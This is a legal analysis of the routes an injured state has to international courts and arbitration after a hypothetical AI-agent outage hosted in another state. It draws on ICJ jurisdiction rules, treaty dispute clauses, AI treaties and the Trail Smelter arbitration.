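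In 1998 the Court held that Canada's reservation covered the dispute, so it could not decide whether the boarding was lawful. The judges said they should interpret a reservation in a natural and reasonable way, taking into account the intentions of the state that made it. They accepted that states sometimes make reservations because they "feel vulnerable about the legality of their position or policy". The Court also said a state remains responsible for its breaches even if no court can examine them.

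Host state A could do the same shortly before relaxing its licensing rules for AI agents, by excluding "disputes concerning the regulation of AI systems" from the Court's jurisdiction. The new reservation would give B clear warning, but B could respond at the Court only if it already had a claim ready to file.

### How six months' notice lets a state escape

Before 2017 a claimant could try to file before the defendant changed its declaration. Iran sued Canada on 27 June 2023, one day after accepting the optional clause for disputes about state immunity. Canada amended its declaration two months later, but this does not affect the case.

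Against the United Kingdom, Latvia and Canada, surprise is no longer possible. Each of these states excludes any claim of which the claimant has not notified it in writing at least six months before filing. Each can also amend its declaration with immediate effect. Penny explains how the two provisions work together. If A has the same wording as the United Kingdom, the sequence would be:

1. On 1 March B writes to A, describes its claim over the outage, and states that it will go to the Court if the two cannot settle.
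2. B waits until 1 September. If it files earlier, its claim falls outside A's consent.
3. On 31 August, or any earlier day, A notifies the UN that it is withdrawing its declaration or adding a reservation for AI disputes or for disputes with B. The change takes effect at once.
4. On 1 September B files. The Court asks whether both states' consent covers the dispute on that day. A's does not, so the case ends.

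Penny concludes that the three states' acceptance is compulsory "in name only", since each can decide which notified cases go ahead. The same now applies to Germany, which added the notice requirement in October 2025. Poland copied the notice requirement too, but changes to its declaration only take effect after six months. If Poland waited until 31 August to amend its declaration, B could still file on 1 September.

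Britain and Canada have given more respectable reasons for the notice rule. In 2017 the British minister Alan Duncan told Parliament that notice would leave room for diplomacy and was already normal in domestic litigation and many treaties. Canada published no explanation when it changed its declaration in 2023, but in 2024 a senior official told a Senate committee that the rule encourages states to talk before going to court and saves the Court's resources. Penny suspects that Iran's claim was part of the reason for Canada's change. Penny reports no official explanation from Latvia, which had copied the British wording.

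The German government told parliament that it wanted a substantive exchange before another state sued. Marquardt connects the change to Nicaragua's pending case against Germany, filed about a month after Nicaragua raised its complaint.

These are fair reasons for requiring notice, but they do not explain why a state should be able to withdraw during the six months. As Penny notes, neither the British nor the Canadian explanation dealt with the combined effect of the notice requirement and the right to withdraw. The United Kingdom still cites its declaration as evidence that it supports the Court, as its legal adviser, Langrish, did at the UN in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter*.

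No claimant has yet tested the combination in court. Robert Kolb regards this kind of manipulation as contrary to the Statute. But the Court said in 2016 that a state is free to provide for withdrawal with immediate effect, and Penny thinks it would take a "courageous Court" to hear a case after such a withdrawal. Even a successful challenge might not help B. If the judges found the withdrawal right invalid and inseparable from the rest of the declaration, the whole declaration would fall with it and the Court would still lack jurisdiction over B's claim.

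Withdrawing publicly in the middle of a dispute about disabled hospitals would hurt A politically, and other states would probably conclude that it expected to lose. A government facing a US$600 million claim might well accept that. Penny proposes that states give up the right to block a case once they have received notice of it. B could ask A for that promise in the assurance, though if A were willing to give it, A might as well agree to a jurisdiction clause.

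### Showing that a dispute exists

The Court also requires that a dispute already exist between the two states when the claimant files. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom, among others, for failing to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The Court accepted the United Kingdom's objection that there was no dispute, because the Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear powers as a group at international conferences without identifying what the United Kingdom in particular had done wrong.

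In 2016 the judges split eight to eight, and the President's casting vote ended the case. The Court held that a defendant must have been aware, or could not have been unaware, that the claimant positively opposed its views. Penny adds that the claimant need not announce that it intends to sue unless one of the declarations requires it.

B should therefore send A a diplomatic note rather than rely on speeches about reckless AI development. The note should identify the outage, the articles of the assurance and the failure B alleges, and ask for an answer by a fixed date. C needs to send its own note, because B's complaint does not create a dispute between A and C. If A does not reply, its silence could help show that a dispute exists. The Gambia wrote to Myanmar in October 2019, received no answer and filed a month later, and the Court accepted that a dispute existed.

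Germany is now raising this objection against Nicaragua, which accuses it of facilitating genocide in Gaza by supporting Israel. Germany's lawyers say they had less than a month to respond and that the formal notification came from a Yahoo address to a general inbox, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Germany urges International Court of Justice to throw out Nicaragua genocide case*. B could easily avoid that argument by delivering the note through its embassy.

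### When the Court would have to judge an absent state

Germany's other main objection concerns Israel, which is not a party to the case, and rests on the *Monetary Gold* principle, which Longobardo (2026) discusses in *The Monetary Gold Principle and Preliminary Objections*. The principle comes from a dispute over the National Bank of Albania's gold, which German forces took from Rome in 1943. The United Kingdom wanted the gold as payment of the damages Albania owed from *Corfu Channel*, and Italy wanted it as compensation for Albania's nationalisation of the bank.

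In 1954 the Court declined to decide Italy's claim because it would have had to determine whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction. Albania's legal interests would have been the very subject matter of the judgment.

Germany argues that the Court cannot decide whether German arms exports were unlawful without first judging Israel's conduct in Gaza (*Germany challenges ICJ jurisdiction in Nicaragua genocide case*, Yeni Şafak). Nicaragua answers that it relies only on Germany's own obligations and that Israel is not an indispensable party (*Statement by the Government of Nicaragua on ICJ Hearings vs Germany*, Orinoco Tribune). The judges began deliberating after the hearings ended on 10 September 2026. The outcome will matter to B, because the developer, the data centre and the user of an AI system are often in different countries.

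Suppose the AI agents that disabled B's hospitals belonged to the intelligence service of another state, D, which ran them on rented servers in A. If B accused A of helping D to break international law, the Court would first have to find that D had broken it, which it probably could not do without D's consent. If B instead accused A of failing to inspect a data centre that A had promised to inspect, the Court could decide the case without judging D.

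The Court drew a similar distinction in 1992, when it allowed Nauru to sue Australia over phosphate mining even though Australia had administered the island together with the United Kingdom and New Zealand. A ruling on Australia's responsibility might affect the other two, but it did not depend on first finding them responsible. An assurance should therefore apply A's duties of licensing, inspection and reporting to every AI system run in its territory, whoever owns it, so that B can prove a breach from A's conduct alone.

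### Duties owed to all do not replace consent

A duty owed to every state does not by itself give C access to the Court, as *East Timor* shows. Indonesia occupied East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, in 1975. In 1989 Australia made a treaty with Indonesia on exploiting the oil under the sea between East Timor and Australia. Portugal, which the UN still regarded as the administering power, sued Australia for violating the East Timorese people's right to self-determination. Portugal and Australia had both accepted the optional clause, but Indonesia had not.

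In 1995 the Court agreed that the duty to respect self-determination is owed to all states, but held that the character of a duty and consent to jurisdiction are "two different things". It dismissed Portugal's case against Australia because it could not judge Australia without deciding whether Indonesia, which had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, had the right to make a treaty with Australia over the seabed off East Timor. In 2006 the Court applied the same reasoning to a claim by the Democratic Republic of the Congo against Rwanda, and held that even the prohibition of genocide does not give it jurisdiction by itself. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because both were parties to the Genocide Convention, which contains a jurisdiction clause.

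### Asking for an advisory opinion

The forgoing states could also go to the Court through the UN General Assembly, which can request an advisory opinion on a legal question without any state's consent. The Assembly decides by majority vote and no state has a veto, so A could lobby against the request but could not block it alone. In 2008 the Assembly voted 77 to 6, with 74 abstentions, to request an opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence.

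A sensible question would be general:

> What are the obligations of States under international law to prevent AI systems within their jurisdiction from causing significant harm to other States, and what are the legal consequences for States that breach them?

In an advisory opinion, the Court could settle much of the doubt about B's and C's position by stating whether customary law contains such a duty, what level of care it requires and whether it is owed to all states. The Court addressed those points for greenhouse gases in its climate opinion of July 2025, 28 months after the General Assembly's request. An opinion on AI could also guide negotiators and later tribunals.

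An advisory opinion binds no state, so the Court could not use one to order A to pay B US$600 million. The Court would also be badly placed to decide contested facts, such as when A's regulators learned of the fault, because A would not have to take part or hand over documents. The opinion could also leave the forgoing states worse off than before. If the judges held that existing law requires only modest vigilance, host states would quote that in later negotiations.

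A more specific question about A's responsibility for the nine-day outage would face the objection that B was trying to avoid the need for A's consent. In 1923, the Court's predecessor refused on this ground to give an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Russia. The present Court has never refused for that reason but has said that it could.

A state that cannot sue may still be able to obtain the Court's opinion through the General Assembly, as Mauritius did in its dispute with the United Kingdom over the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. Mauritius claimed the islands but could not sue, because the British declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes with Commonwealth members. In 2004, when Mauritius was considering leaving the Commonwealth, the United Kingdom extended the exclusion to former members. In 2017 Mauritius persuaded the General Assembly to ask the Court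 for an advisory opinion. The United Kingdom objected that the dispute was bilateral, but the Court answered because the question concerned decolonisation, which was among the Assembly's responsibilities.

In 2019 the Court said the United Kingdom must end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. The United Kingdom replied that the opinion was not binding and continued to administer them. But in 2021, judges hearing a maritime boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives treated the opinion as having settled who had sovereignty over the islands. In May 2025 the British government signed a treaty to hand them over, nearly eight years after the UN General Assembly had asked the Court for its opinion.

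## Jurisdiction clauses agreed before any harm

States A and B have to negotiate a treaty for the assurance anyway, so they can write a court's jurisdiction into it. A jurisdiction clause is an article that lets any party take disputes about the treaty to a named court or tribunal. If the treaty contains one, A consents to be sued under it when it joins, before any harm has occurred, so B needs no further agreement from A to file a case.

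Most clauses cover disputes about the "interpretation or application" of the treaty. This wording lets B argue about what A promised and whether A kept the promise. B can also claim reparation, because the predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 1927 that the power to decide on a breach includes the power to decide on its consequences. The ICJ will also apply the general rules on state responsibility, such as those on attribution, even if the assurance does not repeat them. It will not hear a separate claim that the outage violated B's sovereignty under customary law, because that claim does not concern the treaty.

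### Why most claims rest on treaties

Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, counted 111 cases that claimants had brought to the Court by December 2019 on the basis of consent given in advance. Claimants invoked jurisdiction clauses in 59 of them, the optional clause in 53, and general treaties on settling disputes in 30. Many invoked more than one basis. All thirteen cases filed since 2016 relied on a treaty, and only one also invoked the optional clause. Bonini (2026), in *The International Court of Justice*, reports that jurisdiction clauses alone account for 38 per cent of all contentious cases from 1946 to 2024, and special agreements for 12 per cent.

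One reason is that these clauses are common. The Court's incomplete list has almost 300 treaties that refer to it, and most states belong to at least a few of them. When a major treaty lets its parties opt out of the Court's jurisdiction, only about 20 per cent do so on average.

Governments are also less wary of a jurisdiction clause than of the optional clause, because it covers one subject whose rules they have negotiated themselves. It is harder to escape too, since a state normally has to leave the whole treaty to do so, whereas it can usually amend an optional clause declaration overnight.

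Consent given in a friendly period can therefore matter decades later. The Soviet Union refused almost every such clause until the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government withdrew its reservations to the clauses in several human rights conventions. Georgia used one of those conventions to sue Russia in 2008, and Ukraine did the same in 2017.

Claims under jurisdiction clauses fail slightly more often at the first stage. Vermeer and Akande found that the Court had upheld 39 per cent of them, compared with 45 per cent of claims under the optional clause. This is partly because desperate claimants stretch treaties to cover disputes they were never meant for. B would not have to do this if the assurance covered its kind of accident.

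### Four ways to write the clause

The 1948 Genocide Convention has one of the simplest jurisdiction clauses. Under Article IX, any party to a dispute about the Convention's "interpretation, application or fulfilment" can take it to the ICJ, and this expressly includes disputes about a state's responsibility for genocide. The article sets no negotiating period and requires no attempt at arbitration. With a clause like this, B could file as soon as it had a dispute with A.

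Many later United Nations treaties make the claimant go through several steps. Under Article 29 of the 1979 convention on discrimination against women, which is typical, the parties must first try to negotiate. If that fails, either can request arbitration. If they have not agreed on how to organise the arbitration within six months, either can go to the ICJ. A state may declare when it joins that it is not bound by this procedure.

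The Convention against Torture has almost the same article, and Belgium based its claim against Senegal on it. Belgium asked for arbitration in 2006 and Senegal did not answer. The Court held that Senegal's silence did not stop Belgium from going ahead, so under such a clause A could delay B's claim by ignoring B's letters but could not block it.

The treaties most similar to an accident assurance are two conventions adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor accident. One requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident, and the other deals with emergency assistance. As Vermeer and Akande note, both conventions let a party choose between arbitration and the ICJ. But they also let states opt out of both procedures, and China and the United States did so under the notification convention.

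The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes dispute settlement compulsory, with listed exceptions. Under Article 287 in Part XV, a state may choose in advance between the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the ICJ and two kinds of arbitration. If two states have chosen differently, or one has chosen nothing, their dispute goes to arbitration under Annex VII.

Article 297 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea automatically exempts some disputes from compulsory settlement, mainly about coastal states' control of fishing and marine research. Article 298 lets a state exclude others by declaration, including disputes about sea boundaries, military activities and matters before the UN Security Council. The convention permits no other way of opting out. In 2006 China excluded everything that Article 298 allows, but the Philippines still brought an arbitration against it over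 the South China Sea in 2013. The arbitrators decided most of the claims but declined to rule on a stand-off between Chinese and Philippine vessels at one reef because they considered it a military activity.

A host state would probably ask for a military exception too. The South China Sea case suggests that B could accept one if the arbitrators, not A, decide what counts as military. A clause excluding any activity "which the host state considers" military would be far worse for B, since A could apply it to a commercial developer with one defence contract.

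The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention leaves disputes mainly to diplomacy. Article XIV requires the disputing states to consult each other and settle by peaceful means of their choice. They can go to the ICJ only by mutual consent. The convention's 41-member Executive Council may offer its help, urge the states to begin a procedure and recommend a time limit, but it cannot send the case to the Court over A's objection. The Council or the conference of all parties may ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it, but the opinion would not bind A.

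| Treaty | What must happen first | Who decides if A refuses to cooperate | How A could avoid a court when joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention, Article IX | There must be a dispute | The ICJ | Make a reservation |
| Convention on discrimination against women, Article 29 | Negotiation, a request for arbitration, and six months without agreement on organising it | The ICJ | Make the declaration that Article 29 allows |
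| Law of the Sea Convention, Part XV | An exchange of views | Arbitrators, unless both states chose the same court | Exclude the listed subjects only |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XIV | Consultation | Nobody | It has no need to |

All of these treaties leave a claimant some way to fail, and drafters can learn more from the failures than from the texts.

### Reservations

Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates (UAE) under Article IX of the Genocide Convention in March 2025 and asked for urgent orders. It accused the UAE of complicity in genocide by arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that has fought the Sudanese army since 2023. The UAE denied the accusation and called the case "political theatre", according to Dawn's *ICJ throws out Sudan genocide case against UAE*. But the UAE had joined the convention in 2005 with a reservation to Article IX, as The National's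 *UAE welcomes ICJ ruling to dismiss Sudan case* (2025) reports.

The International Court of Justice refused Sudan's request for urgent orders against the UAE by fourteen votes to two. It then removed the case from its list by nine votes to seven because it "manifestly" lacked jurisdiction, so two months of litigation produced no findings of fact. The Court's press release, *The Court rejects Sudan's Request for the indication of provisional measures* (2025), adds that the UAE must still obey the Convention and remains responsible for any breach.

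A reservation is invalid only if it conflicts with a treaty's object and purpose, which made the UAE's reservation hard for Sudan to challenge. Orakhelashvili, in *Sudan v UAE*, describes how the Court accepted this rule but said that the reservation affected only its jurisdiction and left the duties concerning genocide intact. On that reasoning, a reservation to a jurisdiction clause will almost always be valid. If the Court allows one to a treaty against genocide, it is very unlikely to refuse one to a treaty about AI accidents.

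Oxford Human Rights Hub's *A Manifest Lack of Justice* counts sixteen states with reservations to Article IX, including China, India and the United States. In 2013 the UN Secretary-General launched a campaign to persuade states to withdraw such reservations. According to a handbook from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, the campaign drew attention back to the Court. China and the United States, the two most likely host states, have kept their reservations.

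If the treaty does not mention reservations, general treaty law lets A make one to the dispute article when it joins. The drafter can prevent this with one sentence prohibiting reservations to that article. The issue hardly arises in a bilateral assurance, because a reservation there is only a proposal to change the deal, which B can reject.

If a treaty bans reservations, a host state that would have signed with one may not sign at all. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans reservations to its articles and still has 193 parties, but its dispute article doesn't commit any of them to go to court. If the host state won't sign without a reservation, B has to decide whether a promise that no court has jurisdiction to enforce is worth giving up frontier AI for. I doubt it is, unless B expects something else from the treaty, such as inspections.

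### Duties to negotiate first

Georgia and Russia went to war in August 2008 over South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. On 12 August Georgia sued Russia under the convention on racial discrimination, alleging ethnic cleansing. Article 22 lets a party to the convention take to the Court any dispute about it "which is not settled by negotiation" or by the convention's own procedures. In October the Court issued an interim order to both sides.

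In April 2011 the Court dismissed the case by ten votes to six. It found that the dispute about racial discrimination had arisen only on 9 August, three days before Georgia filed, and that Georgia had not tried to negotiate about it in that time. Earlier talks about the conflict did not count, because they had not dealt with discrimination. The interim order lapsed with the judgment.

The Court read Article 22 as a condition that a claimant must meet before filing. It said that protests and accusations are not negotiations, and that the claimant must make a genuine attempt to discuss the dispute as it relates to the treaty's subject. The claimant need not reach an agreement, and it can stop once the talks fail or become deadlocked. To meet this condition, Ukraine exchanged notes and held meetings with Russia for about two years before suing under the same article, and the Court accepted jurisdiction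 in 2019.

Georgia's position in August 2008 was similar to B's. A state under attack, or with its payment systems down, wants an order at once and has little time for talks. If the assurance copied Article 22, B would have to write to A specifically about the assurance, offer to meet, and give A a fair chance to reply. A might answer politely for months without conceding anything, and B could not be certain when the talks were deadlocked.

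A time limit is much safer than a requirement to show that negotiations are deadlocked. The clause could let any party file thirty days after giving the other written notice of the dispute, even if the other has not replied. It should also state that the waiting period does not prevent a request for urgent orders, though such requests raise problems when no tribunal yet exists.

### Disputes outside the treaty

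Even a clause that binds A without conditions covers only the treaty's subject. The acts the claimant complains of must "fall within the provisions of the Treaty", a phrase Vermeer and Akande quote from the Court's case law. The Court does not refuse a case because it is part of a larger political dispute, but it will decide only the part that the treaty covers.

Ukraine ran into this limit after Russia's invasion in 2022. Russia had justified the invasion partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in the east of the country. Ukraine sued under the Genocide Convention, arguing among other things that Russia had abused the Convention by using a false accusation as a pretext for war. In 2024 the Court held that such an abuse, even if proved, would not breach the Convention. It allowed only Ukraine's request for a finding that Ukraine itself had not committed genocide to proceed.

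When the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda in 2002 over the war in eastern Congo, it relied on nine jurisdiction clauses, and none gave the court jurisdiction. Rwanda had made reservations to the clauses on genocide and racial discrimination. The clause in the convention on discrimination against women failed because Congo had not shown that it had tried to negotiate or arrange an arbitration. Other treaties did not cover the facts of the case.

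An AI treaty can go wrong in the same way if it defines its subject too narrowly. If the assurance covers "accidents" and A's company says a criminal had taken over its agents, State A could argue that the outage was an attack and therefore outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. If the assurance covers only "frontier" systems, A could argue that an older model did the damage. B would have to prove much of its case just to establish jurisdiction.

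The drafters could therefore give the tribunal power over any dispute in which a party claims that an AI system run in another party's territory harmed it. The tribunal would then decide at the merits stage, after seeing evidence, whether the event was really an accident and whether the assurance covers it. Copying the Genocide Convention's express reference to state responsibility and adding "including reparation" would also help, because A would have less to dispute.

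### Withdrawal

The United States ended its optional clause declaration in 1985. It has also left treaty arrangements that gave the ICJ jurisdiction after losing or facing cases under them, including in 2005 and 2018. The Vienna conventions on diplomatic and consular relations each have an optional protocol that sends disputes to the Court, and the United States relied on both protocols against Iran over the Tehran embassy. In 2004 the Court held that the United States had not told 51 Mexicans sentenced to death of their right to contact their consulate. In March 2005 the United States withdrew from the consular protocol.

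In September 2018 Palestine sued the United States over moving its embassy to Jerusalem, relying on the diplomatic protocol. On 3 October, in a case Iran had brought under a 1955 friendship treaty, the Court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to Iranian imports of medicine, food and aircraft safety parts. The same day, the United States announced that it was ending the treaty and leaving the protocol.

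None of these exits stopped a case that was already under way. In 2023 the Court ruled partly for Iran in an earlier claim under the friendship treaty, and both the sanctions case and the embassy case are still on Bonini's list of pending cases. The exits did shut out later claimants, and the United States lost very little by leaving. It kept its rights under the Vienna conventions because the protocols were separate instruments, and the friendship treaty with Iran had long since stopped doing much to keep relations friendly.

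B should therefore refuse to put the dispute clause in an optional protocol. If the clause is in the main text, A can escape the tribunal only by giving up the whole bargain, including B's promise to stay out of frontier AI. That would be a real loss for A, but the loss will shrink over time, because after ten years without a frontier industry B may have no realistic way to start one, and A will know it.

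The length of notice required for withdrawal also matters. Colombia lost a maritime case against Nicaragua in November 2012 and a few days later denounced the Pact of Bogotá, a Latin American treaty on settling disputes that requires a year's notice. Nicaragua filed a new case the day before the year ran out, and in 2016 the Court held that it had jurisdiction.

A treaty's notice period for withdrawal has to be longer than the time a claimant needs to complete all the steps required before filing. If B must negotiate and then wait six months for an arbitration that A will not organise, A can leave a treaty with three months' notice before B can file. Optional clause declarations that require six months' notice of a claim but allow immediate withdrawal create the same problem.

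B may also discover the cause of an accident only after A has withdrawn. The assurance should provide that the tribunal keeps jurisdiction over any accident that happened, or any breach that A committed, before the withdrawal took effect. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule, and the court in Strasbourg has continued to decide cases about Russian conduct from before September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party.

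### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), the first binding international treaty on AI, requires each party to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 29, the parties to a dispute must seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice", which may include the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of government representatives.

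The article gives no court or arbitrator power over an unwilling state, so it is even weaker than the chemical weapons model, which mentions the ICJ. The Conference can help states reach a friendly settlement and recommend how to interpret the convention. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian piece based on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, stresses that the Conference is neither a court nor an authority that can impose sanctions. It adds that the Conference could still build shared expectations of what states must do, and that governments may be slow to ratify partly for that reason.

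In any case, B would have trouble identifying an obligation that had been breached. The convention excludes national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. This research exclusion probably would not cover an agent that reached foreign hospitals during a test. For private companies, each party must address the risks but may choose how to do so. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, especially for most private-sector activities, to limit the treaty's effect.

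The convention is also not yet in force. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the European Union and twenty states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, had signed it by late October 2026. China had not signed, and only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect three months or slightly more after it has five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027.

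A party may leave the convention with about three months' notice. The convention prohibits nearly all reservations, but a state has little reason to make one to Article 29.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to halt development of AI that surpasses human ability. The draft would ban large training runs everywhere but let existing AI systems keep running, so an accident like the one in B could still happen under it.

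Under Article XI, a party with a concern first notifies the other party, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The other party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft builds, allows 10 days for an answer. If B had complained on the first day of its nine-day outage, A's explanation would have been due before the outage ended. No court could get an answer that quickly, and an accident assurance would do well to copy this procedure.

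If the answer does not satisfy the complaining party, it can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. The Council may call on the treaty's technical body for documents, closed sessions of experts and suggestions for resolving the matter. If it finds a violation, it can:

- require more monitoring or tighter restrictions on AI activities
- require a state to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
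- recommend "Protective Actions", which in the draft range up to cyber operations and military strikes against AI facilities

The list does not include compensation, and there is no route to the ICJ or to arbitration. The notes to the article describe the Chemical Weapons Convention as encouraging parties to go to the Court, but this overstates the Convention, because its Article XIV requires both sides to agree.

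### A third state's complaint against a Council member

The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and every positive decision needs consensus. If State A is the United States and B is any state outside the Council, B can send its notice and will get an answer within days. The answer might be "we have looked into this and found no violation", which would satisfy Article XI.

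B then turns to the Council. Even with China's support, the Council can find a violation only if the United States agrees that it committed one, because the draft does not require a member to step aside when it is the accused. For the same reason, B cannot obtain a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at short notice) in the United States without US consent.

B will also struggle to find out what happened. The technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, but it has no such duty towards B. Inspectors report to the Council, which may invite other parties to its discussions and give them sensitive information, but it chooses whom to invite by consensus. The accused state would therefore see evidence that the injured state might not see.

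Article XII of the draft lets B act alone in only one way, by taking Protective Actions where there is credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. But an accident with an ordinary AI agent would not normally be such evidence, and a small state can hardly sabotage American data centres. It would also be strange if B could attack a computer cluster but not claim compensation for its ruined hospital equipment.

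The draft was designed to stop superintelligence, and its Council reflects a judgment that neither great power would join a body that could overrule it. The researchers also present the text as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate the details. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a Council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, the parties elect the other ten, and most decisions are by majority. The other members could therefore outvote the United States, and B might have a seat. It is unclear whether the United States or China would sign this version.

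Making the accused member abstain, as the UN Charter requires of parties to a dispute in certain Security Council votes, would not fix the smaller Council. With only two members, China alone would judge complaints against the United States, and the United States alone would judge complaints against China. Neither would accept that, and B would also have reason to worry about the verdict, because the two members could trade one complaint against another.

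The forgoing states could instead leave the Council in charge of stopping dangerous development and send claims for harm to judges or arbitrators under a separate article. They would need to protect that article against amendment, because in the draft, amendments take effect when the Council's members agree, without the other parties' consent. The United States and China could therefore delete B's right to go to court while B was preparing its claim. If B objected and wanted to leave, it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters of AI chips.

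## Arbitration and settlement agreed after the harm

If the assurance has no jurisdiction clause, or A has escaped from it, B can still ask A after the outage to sign a special agreement sending the dispute to a court or to arbitrators the two states choose. The agreement has to settle the questions, judges, law, timetable, access to evidence and costs, which a standing court's rules would otherwise cover. Because A has to sign, it can bargain over each of these, and it may agree to submit some questions but not others.

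### The smelter at Trail

The best-known special agreement about harm across a border concerned a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains the agreement and the arbitrators' two awards. A private Canadian company processed zinc and lead there, about seven miles from the American border. In 1925 and 1927 the company put up two stacks 409 feet high and expanded production, and its sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. The fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley onto farms and forests in the state of Washington.

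At first the company settled with farmers directly. After a landowner named J. H. Stroh complained in 1926, it investigated, accepted that it was doing damage and paid a number of them. In August 1928 the farmers formed an association whose members could not settle without the written consent of most of its board, and there were no private settlements after that.

Earlier that month the two governments had asked the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian body for boundary questions, to investigate. Its reports were not binding. In February 1931 it unanimously recommended US$350,000 for all damage up to 1 January 1932, along with new equipment to cut the fumes. It allowed nothing for lost trade, according to the United Nations summary of the report. Canada wanted to adopt the report. The United States objected to the report's definition of damage, which did not require the smelter to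 prevent occasional harm from unusual weather. In February 1933 the United States complained that the damage was continuing, and negotiations resumed.

The result was a convention signed in Ottawa on 15 April 1935. Canada agreed to pay the same US$350,000 for damage before 1932, and did so that November. The convention left four questions to three arbitrators:

1. Had the smelter caused damage in Washington since 1 January 1932, and if so, how much should Canada pay?
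2. Should the smelter have to refrain from causing damage there in future?
3. What operating rules should it follow?
4. What compensation, if any, should follow from the answers to questions 2 and 3?

Each government appointed one arbitrator, and the two governments together chose a Belgian chairman, Jan Hostie. If they had failed to agree within nine months, an official of the Permanent Court of Arbitration would have chosen the chairman, so neither side could block the case by rejecting every candidate.

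The arbitrators had to apply US law and practice on similar questions, as well as international law, and to look for a solution "just to all parties concerned". Canada had written in 1934 that it would be satisfied with the principles American courts used. Those courts had already decided smelter cases, while the arbitrators knew of no international decision on air pollution. The arbitrators relied mainly on US Supreme Court rulings in pollution suits brought by US states, including Georgia's suit against copper smelters in Tennessee.

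The arbitrators drew the case's most famous holding from these rulings, that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" so as to injure another by fumes, when the case is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. They also held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, although a private company owned it.

### What the scientists contributed

The arbitrators toured the valley in July 1937 and heard witnesses until September. Everyone agreed that the trees were in poor condition. The American experts mostly blamed sulphur dioxide, and the Canadian experts blamed insects, drought, fires and careless logging. The arbitrators thought the experts were honest but possibly too attached to the causes their own side favoured.

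The most useful evidence came from automatic recorders that both governments had installed to measure sulphur dioxide in the air. These showed the gas arriving at places many miles apart at almost the same moment. Both sides' experts had assumed that surface winds carried the gas, but that could not explain this pattern. The arbitrators concluded that the gas travelled down the valley at a higher level and came down in many places at once when the morning sun warmed the ground.

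Even so, the arbitrators told the governments in early 1938 that they did not know enough to write permanent operating rules. The governments gave them about three more years. The two scientists who had been advising the arbitrators, one named by each government, became technical consultants with power to direct how the smelter operated. Their staff measured the air with balloons and aircraft, and Canada paid the cost.

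### The money

For the period from 1932 the United States claimed US$2,100,011.17, including US$250,855.01 in interest. In April 1938 the arbitrators awarded US$78,000 for damage from 1 January 1932 to 1 October 1937, less than 4 per cent of the claim.

| What the United States claimed for | Award | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland and other cleared land, and uncleared land without timber | US$62,000 | The fumes had reduced crops and the value of some land |
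| Timberland | US$16,000 | The fumes had damaged trees |
| Livestock | Nothing | No proof of harm beyond the loss of feed, which the crop award covered |
| Property in the town of Northport | Nothing | No proof of damage |
| Lost business | Nothing | Too indirect, remote and uncertain |
| Violation of sovereignty, measured by the cost of investigating | Nothing | The convention did not cover it |
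| Interest on the US$350,000 | Nothing | Canada had paid on time |

EBSCO's *Arbitration Affirms National Responsibility for Pollution* gives the payment as US$78,179.51. The difference from the US$78,000 award is exactly fourteen days' interest at the 6 per cent the arbitrators allowed from the date of the award until payment.

The United States then asked the arbitrators to reconsider its claim for investigation costs, and it claimed US$34,807 for new damage after October 1937. In March 1941 the arbitrators rejected both requests. They refused to reopen a final decision over an alleged mistake of law, and they found no proof that the fumes had caused any injury between 1937 and 1940. Canada therefore paid US$428,000 in all, apart from interest. The dispute formally ended only in 1950, when, as EBSCO reports, the United States returned US$8,828.19 that it had not spent.

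### Operating rules and future damage

The 1941 award capped the smelter's hourly release of sulphur at between zero and eleven tons, depending on the season, time of day, wind and air turbulence. Rain or snow lowered the cap by two tons. If a recorder six miles downriver showed too much gas for 40 minutes in the growing season while the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions further or stop altogether.

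Both governments received monthly summaries of the plant's sulphur output, and either could send inspectors. From 1943 either could also ask for a change in the rules. If the other objected, two scientists would decide, with a third to break a deadlock. The arbitrators rejected an American proposal for fixed payments whenever the readings passed a set level, because it would have hampered the smelter unnecessarily.

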